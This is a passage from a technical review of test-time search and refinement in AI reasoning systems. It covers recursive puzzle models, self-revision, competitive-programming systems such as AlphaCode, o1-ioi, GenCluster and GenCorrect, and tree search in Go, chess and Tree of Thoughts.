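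*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) got better results by removing most of this design. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network of two layers. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state, updates the working state six times, and then updates the answer once. Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the model takes up to sixteen steps. One step therefore runs through 42 layers, and sixteen steps run through 672. TRM solved 87% of the same Sudokus with 5 million parameters. Using two networks, as HRM does, lowered that to 82%, and using four layers instead of two lowered it to 80%. The largest drop, to 57%, came from training TRM in a similar way to HRM, which assigns credit only to the last few operations before each answer.

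Both models also attempt ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested which parts of HRM produced its score in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks from the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the harder second version. Replacing its two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by at most about five percentage points. The loop around the networks mattered far more, since allowing one refinement added 13 points and eight loops doubled the score.

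Most of that benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but run only once at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single loop. Running more loops at test time added less. Similarly, the Hex network learned to play in one pass what a search had found in thousands of simulations. ARC Prize also found that HRM works only on puzzles whose identifying codes it saw in training. HRM trains on the worked examples of each test puzzle, though never on the final answer, so it learns much of each rule before the test begins. When the analysts removed all the other puzzles from its training, it still scored 31% on the public tasks, compared with 41% originally.

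TRM used voting to reach its score of 45% on the first version of the benchmark. The model answers many rotated, reflected or recoloured copies of each puzzle, and the most common answer is chosen. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, attribute much of the score to this procedure, which combines many candidates rather than refining one.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined what HRM does between passes. On an individual Sudoku, the error usually stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once. These drops happen at different times on different puzzles, so the error averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly, as it would if each solution improved gradually. The state can also settle at a point that gives a wrong answer and stay there, as the candidate in the two-valley example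 did at 1.

They conclude that HRM is guessing. The sudden drops alone don't establish this, because people also solve puzzles suddenly after long preparation, and useful progress in the hidden state might not show in the answer. Their other experiments are more persuasive. HRM sometimes failed on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, which is trivial for anyone following the rules. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this but raised accuracy on the hard set only from 55% to 60%. Giving the system many more attempts, by altering the input and combining several trained versions of the model, raised accuracy to 97%.

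*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that assigns an energy to its hidden state and moves the state downhill in energy on each pass. The paper is the closest thing to a follow-up to the EBT and shares three authors with it, but the researchers tested the network only on puzzles. With 1.8 million parameters, it solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in one attempt, and 99.9% when it ran five times and kept the answer with the lowest energy. When the researchers replaced the descent with a directly learned update, accuracy in one attempt fell from 99% to 60%. That comparison overstates the benefit of the energy, because they kept a training method designed for descent, and other looped networks without an energy reach 94% to 98%. On a set of hard mazes, the new network scored 87.4% and the best rival 87.0%, a difference well within the variation between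 training runs.

### Revising in words

A language model can refine a candidate solution by rereading it. A developer might ask the model to solve a problem, find mistakes in its solution, and then write a corrected version. The model has no gradient to follow when it revises, and the criticism comes from the same network that made the mistakes.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models can improve their answers to reasoning problems by reviewing them. Without outside information about whether their answers were right, the models generally did no better after review and often did worse. They improved when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

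Simple arithmetic shows how more thought can lower accuracy. Suppose that a model answers a share s of problems correctly, that a round of revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f, and that it spoils a right answer with probability b. Accuracy after the round is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)f

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − s)f is greater than sb. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Although the fix rate is twice the spoil rate, accuracy falls to 76% because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Another round lowers it to 73%. If the rates stay the same, accuracy approaches f/(f + b), or 67%, whatever its starting value. A reliable test that protected right answers would make b zero, and one round would then raise accuracy from 80% to 84%.

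Models such as o1 and R1 learned to revise through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer and makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. Checking earns more reward if it corrects more answers than it ruins, so this training favours a high f and a low b. In their chains of thought, these models often return to an earlier step, find a mistake and change their approach, without outside feedback while they reason. The 2023 finding applies to models prompted to revise but not trained to do so, and it no longer holds in general.

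It is less clear how far the habit extends beyond its training. Gladstone and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and that it often makes models worse at other tasks, such as writing. They also cite evidence that it mainly makes a model's existing patterns of reasoning more likely instead of creating new ones. If they are right, training can teach a model to use its existing checks more often, but not to notice errors it could not already recognise.

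### Running for longer than in training

All of these systems can take extra steps at test time, but those steps help only if the network behaves well in states that training seldom reached. Energy descent has the best record on puzzles and algorithms. Du and colleagues trained with five steps on graphs of up to ten points, and further steps continued to reduce the error on graphs of thirty. A recurrent network trained the same way did not improve with more steps. Chen and colleagues trained with four iterations and still saw gains beyond that, although each extra iteration added less. The evidence is weaker for language. Gladstone and colleagues could not reliably train an EBT with more than three steps, and they measured its gains from running longer in very small models.

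Looped transformers are less predictable when run for more loops than they were trained with. *ARLoop* (2026) trained language models with up to four loops and then ran them with as many as eight. Each additional loop needs a few extra parameters. Even after these were trained on half a billion more tokens, perplexity did not improve beyond four loops. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that extra loops help for a limited range past the training depth, after which performance can decline.

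A looped network can learn a general procedure, but training does not reliably find one, so even two runs of the same design can differ. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), looped transformers learned to add binary numbers. The best stayed accurate on numbers much longer than any in training, while the accuracy of others collapsed on numbers only slightly longer. Accuracy varied roughly ten times as much between runs as it did for ordinary transformers.

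One remedy is to vary the number of steps during training, so that the network cannot depend on a fixed schedule. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes language models trained this way, with the number of loops drawn at random around an average of 4, 8 or 32. EBTs also need this variation. When Gladstone and colleagues fixed the number of steps during training, taking more steps at test time brought no gain.

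Another remedy is to train the state to settle, so that extra passes do no harm. This suits a Sudoku, which has a final answer, but some problems require a new result at every step. One example is simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together by a fixed rule. For these problems, *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* calls a settled state "the wrong target", because a network can't compute new results once its state stops changing.

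Revision in words has no fixed number of steps, so a model can write far more on a hard problem than on an easy one. The length of text the model accepts and the quality of its checks limit how far revision can go. Whether answers keep improving at lengths well beyond those in training, which is called compute extrapolation, depends on the model and the task.

### Recognising a finished answer

An energy's gradient shrinks as the candidate nears the bottom of a valley, so it can be used to decide when to stop, without extra computation. Chen and colleagues stopped each run once the gradient was small enough. This used about a tenth of the compute of a fixed number of iterations, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme stayed at 99.9%. The method required training that rewarded the network when correct answers settled and penalised it when wrong ones did. Without that part of the training, accuracy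 in one attempt fell to 45%.

Some runs still settled on wrong answers, but at higher energies than the correct ones. So when the researchers chose among several finished runs, picking the one with the lowest energy worked better than picking the one that had settled most completely. A system with only one run has nothing to compare it with, so it would need to have learned what energy a correct answer normally has.

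A plain looped network has no energy value to check. Its developers can instead watch for the state to stop changing, or train an extra output to predict whether the answer is right. HRM and TRM have such an output, but according to Jolicoeur-Martineau it saves time only in training, and at test time both models run all sixteen steps to get the best accuracy. Running every step can make answers worse on easy problems. Ren and Liu gave HRM Sudokus with one cell or one row missing, and it kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. In some cases it found the solution within two passes and then replaced it with a wrong one.

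A language model stops when it produces a token that ends its reasoning, and it selects that token the same way as any other. It may first write that it has checked the result, but a model that cannot detect its mistake will write this about a wrong answer too. A failed test is much better evidence about whether a program is correct, which is one reason so much work on search uses competitive programming.

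## Sampling many candidates and choosing a few: competitive programming

Competitors in a programming contest typically have about three hours to write programs that solve five to ten problems. Each problem comes with one or two example tests, which pair an input with its correct output, and competitors can run their programs on these as often as they like. When they submit a program, the organisers' server runs it on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed, often without explaining a failure. Wrong submissions bring penalties, and some contests cap the number of submissions. A system that searches for solutions can therefore check candidates freely against the example tests, which are a weak verifier, but can use the stronger hidden tests only a few times.

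*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such contests with Backspace, a problem of medium difficulty from the contest website Codeforces. A program receives two strings of letters, s and t, and must decide whether a person typing s could produce t by pressing the Backspace key in place of some of the letters. Trying every combination of key presses means 32 attempts for the five letters of "ababa". A program that did this would pass the example tests but run out of time on long inputs, because s can have 100,000 letters and the time limit is two seconds. A fast solution compares the strings backwards from their ends. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it drops the last two letters of s, because pressing Backspace both skips a letter and deletes the one before it. AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest system,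 wrote a program that uses this faster method.

### How AlphaCode found and chose its programs

AlphaCode's generator trained first on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on more than 13,000 contest problems and the programs people submitted for them. The largest version had 41 billion parameters. The evaluation problems all appeared online after the training data, and copying whole programs from that data solved none of the validation problems.

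AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem. To avoid near-copies of one program, the researchers varied the prompts, asking for half the programs in Python and half in C++. They also added a difficulty rating and labels for possible methods, as in the training data, but picked these at random because they are not available during a real contest. The random labels improved the results, perhaps by steering the model towards different approaches.

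The system then ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99% of them. On average, 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed, or 7,300 out of a million. For about 8% of problems, none of a million programs passed.

AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, so it still had to choose among thousands. Suppose that 7,000 programs remain and 70 of them are correct. Ten random picks would include a correct one only about 10% of the time. AlphaCode improved on this by clustering programs that produced identical outputs on new test inputs, which a second model wrote from the problem statement. This did not require the correct outputs, because the system only compared the programs' outputs with one another. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. In the example, the 70 correct programs would agree on every valid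 input and form one cluster, and the system would submit one of them unless ten or more clusters of wrong programs were larger. Choosing by cluster size works well only if wrong programs fail in many different ways, because programs that make the same mistake can also form large clusters.

The table shows the largest model's results without clustering on a validation set of 117 problems. The last column is the number of extra programs over the whole set divided by the number of extra problems solved.

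| Programs per problem | Problems solved | Gain in percentage points | Extra programs per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | | |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 7.0 | 130,000 |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 4.3 | 2.1 million |
| 1 million | 31.8% | 3.6 | 25 million |

The solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, though each tenfold increase added slightly less than the one before. The last increase took about 105 million extra programs in total and solved about four more problems. Better selection improved the solve rate with far fewer programs. With clustering, the model solved 31.8% of the problems from 100,000 programs per problem, the same share it solved from a million without clustering. When the researchers used neither clustering nor the filter and submitted ten programs at random, drawing more samples did not help.

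A better generator also made sampling more productive. With 1,000 programs per problem, the versions with 9 billion and 41 billion parameters both solved 16.9% of the problems, but with a million, the larger one solved 31.8% and the smaller one 30.1%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern across model sizes and concluded that a better model could match a worse one with exponentially fewer samples.

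They also ran AlphaCode on ten recent Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, it finished in the top 54% and used 2.4 submissions per solved problem. When the researchers lifted the limit of ten submissions, it rose to the top 49% and used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem, so the limit had evidently kept it from submitting some correct programs.

### AlphaCode 2

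Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode with the same stages and a much stronger generator, based on the company's Gemini Pro model. The developers trained several versions of the generator and drew up to a million samples per problem across them, which added variety. Filtering with the example tests removed about 95% of the programs and left an average of 50,000 per problem. AlphaCode 2 kept the ten largest clusters and used a separate model, which estimates whether a program is correct, to select one program from each.

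AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of human competitors. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode had achieved with a million. The developers considered it too costly to run at scale and noted that it relied heavily on filtering out bad programs. When people specified additional properties for the filter to check, people and the system together performed above the 90th percentile.

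### Three scores from one olympiad

AlphaCode wrote its programs without a chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 reasons first, and within a single attempt it can also run its code, find a mistake and fix it. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version with extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is divided into subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some points. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

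OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi used those submissions. The model treated every subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for each. It also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and programs, called validators, to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. As in AlphaCode, programs that gave the same outputs on these inputs formed a cluster.

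The system then ranked the clusters by score rather than by size. A program's score combined a learned estimate of its quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The researchers set the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads. The system submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and dropped a subtask once it had full marks. If it had solved an easier subtask, it also rejected programs for harder subtasks when their outputs on the easier inputs differed from those of the successful program.

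With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points in the live contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. If it had submitted 50 of its programs at random, it would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

We can use these three scores to distinguish how well the system found solutions from how well it chose among them. The model had written programs worth at least 362 points. Choosing submissions at random would have earned only 156 of those points, and the elaborate selection procedure added 57. The remaining 149 were in programs that the system had written but did not submit. In this contest, then, choosing solutions limited the system's score more than finding them did. A perfect selector would have won a gold medal with the same model and candidates.

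On Codeforces problems, the much simpler rule of rejecting programs that failed the public tests accounted for 285 of the 407 rating points that o1-ioi gained from the full selection procedure. Its rating was 1807 with no selection, 2092 with this filter alone, and 2214 with the full procedure.

### What changed with o3

OpenAI later tested an early version of its next model, o3, on the same six IOI problems. This time the researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most test-time compute. They did not divide the problems into subtasks, generate test inputs or cluster the programs. The model scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold. The test was retrospective, but the contest took place after the model's training data ended, and the researchers also searched for leaked copies of the problems.

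o3 now did part of the selection within each attempt. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was simple, slow and more likely to be right, then ran both programs on small random inputs and checked whether their outputs differed. For Backspace, the second program could be the one that tries all 32 combinations for a five-letter string. This behavior emerged from reinforcement learning and was not programmed by OpenAI.

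Before submitting a program, o3 may therefore have already run checks that AlphaCode had to leave to an external process. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that such learned techniques "eliminated the need for the hand-engineered clustering and selection pipelines" of o1-ioi. Without such a pipeline, o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, which is 510 points higher than o1-ioi reached with one. At the IOI, though, o3 produced about a thousand candidates for each problem and used a rule to choose among them.

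### Choosing is harder on harder problems

Nvidia researchers soon returned to large-scale selection, this time with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, GenCluster, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each subtask of the 2025 olympiad, GenCluster wrote 5,000 programs and clustered them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs. It then ranked the clusters by their number of wins in a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning represented each cluster against ten randomly chosen opponents, and the language model judged which of the two programs in each match was better.

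GenCluster scored 446.75 within the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The margin is narrow and the score comes from a single run, but the researchers also tried other ways of choosing from the same pool of programs, and the results differed greatly between methods.

| How the system chose its submissions | Score at IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
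| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoning program from each cluster | 446.75 |

Ranking clusters by size, which had helped AlphaCode so much, did no better than random choice. Models rarely solve the hardest IOI problems, so the programs in the largest clusters are likely to share a mistake. Choosing the solution with the longest reasoning, a rule close to the one OpenAI had used for o3, did worse than random choice, though it helped when choosing a representative from within a cluster. Samadi and colleagues note that long reasoning can reflect confusion as well as care. A rule that works for one model and contest may fail for another, so o3's success with a simple rule does not show that selection has become easy.

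GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 with 50 candidate programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. But the best score available in the pool rose faster, so the gap between that score and GenCluster's widened. Adding test inputs separated right programs from wrong ones more cleanly, but it also created more clusters for the system to rank.

Generating 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks took about 7.3 billion tokens in total, or some 37,000 per program including the reasoning, and the tournament to choose among them took another 7.3 billion. The model was still an imperfect judge. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that on the same olympiad, candidates chosen by a language model scored much lower than those chosen by their true scores. In that study, a language model was a competitive judge on olympiad mathematics and physics but did worse than a human judge on programming.

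### Learning from rejected submissions

GenCluster writes all its programs before submitting any, so a rejected submission may change which program it submits next but can't lead it to write a new one. Several later systems include the results of earlier submissions in the prompt for new candidates, which makes their search closer to deliberate revision.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that had up to 50 rounds for each IOI 2025 problem. In each round it wrote 20 programs, submitted one and used the judge's verdict in the next round. It scored 343.37, enough for a silver medal, with at most 1,000 programs per problem. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes its successor, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. This model wrote 40 candidates per round and also drew on insights from other subtasks of the same problem. It scored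 439.28 within 2,000 generations, about one point above the gold threshold.

The same model reached 507.66 within 5,000 generations. At 40 candidates per round, that would take 125 rounds, more than the 50 allotted to each subtask, so the lower score is the fairer comparison with human results. The feedback was especially useful on a problem that asked for a good approximate method and gave partial credit for improvements. The model scored more than 86 out of 100 points on it within five rounds.

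In September 2026, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, introduced GenCorrect, which spends its 50 submissions in five batches of ten. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. The system picks ten that differ from one another. It starts with one that looks complete and repeatedly adds the program least similar to those it has already picked. It then groups the rest around these ten and takes the most complete-looking program from each group.
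3. It submits the ten programs and records the best score so far on each subtask.
4. It gives the model those scores and a few earlier programs, and asks it to choose one unfinished subtask and write a better solution.

The second step compares the text of the programs without running them on test inputs, so GenCorrect does little to predict which programs are correct. It uses early submissions mainly to identify which subtasks remain unsolved, whereas o1-ioi and GenCluster focus on selecting correct programs before submission.

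On IOI 2025, the larger of two models scored an average of 343.9 after the first round, passed the gold threshold after the third, and finished at 502.0 after the fifth. The smaller model started higher, at 360.6, but passed the threshold after the fourth round and finished at 468.2. Over the last four rounds, the larger model gained an average of about 40 points per round and the smaller one about 27.

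If the larger model could submit all 200 programs from a single batch, it would score 505 points on average, about as many as it won over all five rounds. With only ten submissions from that batch, it scored 344. Feedback helped it gain the rest, though the later rounds also allowed 40 more submissions. The kind of feedback seems to matter too. GenCorrect added less than one problem on average at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team contest with 12 problems, where the judge reports only whether a program solves the whole problem. This gives the model less information than a score for every subtask.

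### The 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues then ran a specialised version of GenCorrect during IOI 2026, before the problems became public. It had the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold threshold was 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

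The researchers expected a fifth round of 200 programs to add little, so they generated 1,000 instead. To produce that many, they reduced the numerical precision of the model's parameters, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its average score for a single program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8% on the 2025 problems. To choose among the candidates, they returned to running the programs. The model wrote test generators, validators and a scoring script, and the system submitted the ten programs that the script ranked highest.

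After the contest, the researchers ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live result was therefore not a fluke, although the weakest of these runs would have finished just behind the best contestant. The adaptations for the contest may have added a few points, but the live score differed from the average by 14, which is well within the variation between runs.

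The live run used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with people holds time and submissions equal, but not resources.

### Live contests on Codeforces and AtCoder

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that their system finished first in three live Codeforces rounds in March, ahead of every human participant. Two of the rounds were in Division 2, which is aimed at lower-rated competitors, although stronger players also took part. The third combined both divisions. GrandCode solved every problem, taking between 51 and 101 minutes per round.

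The team calculated GrandCode's scores in two ways. The higher totals came from submitting each solution as soon as it was ready, using separate accounts, and left out some penalties for repeated attempts. The lower totals came from using one account per contest and delaying submissions until the human participants had nearly finished. GrandCode came first even on the lower totals. Codeforces restricts the use of AI systems in rated rounds, under a rule its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, announced on the site. The team acknowledges that accounts suspected of using AI face removal.

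GrandCode first estimates how hard a problem is. For an easy one, it writes a solution directly. For a hard one, a smaller model proposes a possible property of the problem, such as a formula for the answer, and tests it against a slow program on small inputs. The system adds properties that pass to the main model's prompt. Other models write inputs meant to make each candidate program fail, and the system keeps any input on which two candidates disagree. On 50 real problems, programs that passed a basic set of generated tests also passed the official ones in 42 cases. Adding these inputs raised this to 48, and using feedback from failed submissions raised it to 50.

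On the hardest problems, GrandCode also continues training while it works, updating some of the model's parameters based on how well its candidates for that problem perform. The updates are meant to produce one excellent program rather than improve the average candidate. In a test on 100 problems, this increased the share solved from 81% to 85%.

In July 2026, OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, against 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system won both divisions, one for open-ended optimisation and one for problems with exact solutions. In the second division, which lasted seven hours, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system's score was the maximum,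 since AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the problems as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points.

OpenAI's system took much longer on the two hardest problems than on the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours it had made several failed attempts at both. It solved one after about three hours and the other last. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had usually solved every problem from earlier contests in under an hour. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, said that AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless. Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness (a program around the model) that scaled its compute at test time.

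### Whether learned reasoning replaced engineered search

After o3, OpenAI entered general-purpose reasoning models in ICPC 2025. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), said that the reasoning system itself selected which answers to submit, with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system's first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the last on its ninth submission. The best human team solved 11. Clustering or a tournament can add little when a model's first answer is nearly always right.

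Systems with an outside search still gain from it, however. With one program per problem, the smaller model of Ficek and colleagues scored 130 points on IOI 2025 before its specialised training. Training raised the score to 291, and GenCorrect raised it to 468. Search therefore added 177 points, slightly more than the 161 from training, even though the model already reasoned at length. *Solvita* (2026) reports a similar benefit for stronger models. On 76 Codeforces problems, three models had estimated ratings between 2700 and 2850 alone, and at least 3000 inside an outer loop. This comparison assumes that the models had not seen the problems. The contests date from 2024, so their solutions had long been public, though *Solvita* describes them as later than the models' training data.

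These findings are compatible if outside search matters most for problems that a model solves only some of the time. More attempts add little when the pass rate is close to one, and nothing when it is zero. In between, extra candidates and feedback can determine whether the model solves the problem. At ICPC, the one such problem took nine submissions, and the two at AtCoder took hours. GrandCode fits this pattern. Its training raised the share of problems solved from 64% to 81%, and further training during the test added four points, mostly on hard problems. As models improve, problems that once needed thousands of candidates need only one, and search becomes useful for harder problems instead.

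Learned reasoning has reduced the number of candidates, but each one now takes far more computation. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem, while GenCorrect wrote at most 1,800 in its live run. AlphaCode's programs had at most 768 tokens each, or 768 million tokens for a million programs. The model behind GenCorrect averaged about 84,000 tokens per program on the 2025 problems, most of them reasoning. At that length, 1,800 programs come to about 150 million tokens. The number of candidates has therefore fallen more than 500-fold, but the number of tokens has fallen only about fivefold, or less if AlphaCode's programs were shorter than the maximum. The compute per token is roughly similar, since AlphaCode's largest model had 41 billion parameters and the newer model uses 55 billion for each token.

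By this estimate, the two systems used a similar order of magnitude of compute on each problem, but AlphaCode performed like an average Codeforces competitor, while GenCorrect outscored the best human at the IOI. Learned reasoning has therefore made search much more productive. Models now do some of the testing and revising that engineers used to build around them, and at the highest level, learned reasoning may make elaborate selection unnecessary. The hardest contest problems still require many attempts.

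## Searching through partial solutions, and learning to search in words

AlphaCode finished writing each program before judging it, so even if the third line was wrong, it still used compute on the rest. A system can instead judge candidates while they are incomplete, extend the promising ones and drop the others.

This can save a great deal of work. In the earlier example, a generator has a one-half chance of getting each of 20 lines right, so it writes about a million programs for every correct one. With a perfect judge of each new line, it would write only 40 lines on average, two for each line of the program. A judge that accepts every right line and half of the wrong ones would still reduce the million programs to about 3,300, and one that accepts only a tenth of the wrong ones would reduce them to about seven. The method therefore depends on how well a system can judge unfinished work,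 and the clearest successes come from board games.

### Tree search in Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, called the prior, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win.

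The program uses this network in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every branch it stores the prior P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. It then repeats four steps:

1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U at each node until reaching a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
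2. *Expand.* Add the legal moves from that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* Run the network once on the position to get its value and the priors of its moves.
4. *Back up.* Return along the path, adding one to each visit count and including the new value in each average.

The term U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, a is the move, the sum counts the visits to all moves b from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The table shows an invented position after 100 visits, with c = 1.

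| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Although C looks worst so far, the search tries it next because a single visit is little evidence. If the new visit returns a value of 0, C's total falls below 0.45 and the search moves to B. So each evaluation changes what the search examines next. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds and favoured the moves with the most visits.

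Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much the search added. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing the move with the highest prior, was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion using search. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

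The method also works in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so a good network made up for searching almost 900 times fewer positions. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

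### Turning slow search into fast judgement

AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by learning from its own searches. Each position from a self-play game gives it two targets: the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the final result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a value v that differs from the result, the second penalises priors p that differ from the search's preferences, and the third penalises large parameters. The constant c here differs from the one in the search. After each round of training, the network guides stronger searches, as in the Hex program.

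Anthony and colleagues, who developed that loop independently, called it expert iteration. The tree search is the expert, working out one position at a time, and the network is the apprentice that must generalise from those positions to others. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move that the search chose and another on the search's visit counts. The two predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves were nearly equally good, so training can concentrate on the decisions that matter.

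As training went on, networks playing without search comfortably beat the full searches from earlier rounds. Search with the final network won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. Both sides ran 10,000 simulations per move.

However, the network never learns everything that search finds. After 40 days of imitating its own searches, AlphaGo Zero's network was still more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search than with it. On its own, the network has to rely on what a position has in common with others, so it can miss details that a search could examine.

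### Searching over thoughts and plans

Several researchers tried to give language models the same kind of search. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), each node is a partial solution in words, and the same language model proposes the next steps and judges them. The best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model lists possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In response to a second prompt, it judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model judges each partial solution three times, and the system keeps the best five and continues from those. From 4, 4 and 10, one branch reaches the answer with 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

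On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought solved 4%. The tree search solved 45% when it kept only one partial solution at each step, and 74% when it kept five. When GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains for each puzzle, at least one was right for 49% of the puzzles. The chains did badly because about 60% of them made 24 impossible to reach with their first step.

The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well because it has three clearly separate steps and a little arithmetic often shows that a branch cannot reach 24. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, called such tests "somewhat contrived". Researchers still use the puzzle to illustrate new tree-search software, as in *Framework of Thoughts* (2026).

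Wang and colleagues studied programming contest problems, where repeated sampling often produces small variations on the same wrong idea. They suspected that the idea mattered more than the code, so they had GPT-4o-mini write several plans for each problem and 25 programs from each plan. Programs from the same plan tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A correct hint of only ten tokens also raised the model's success rate.

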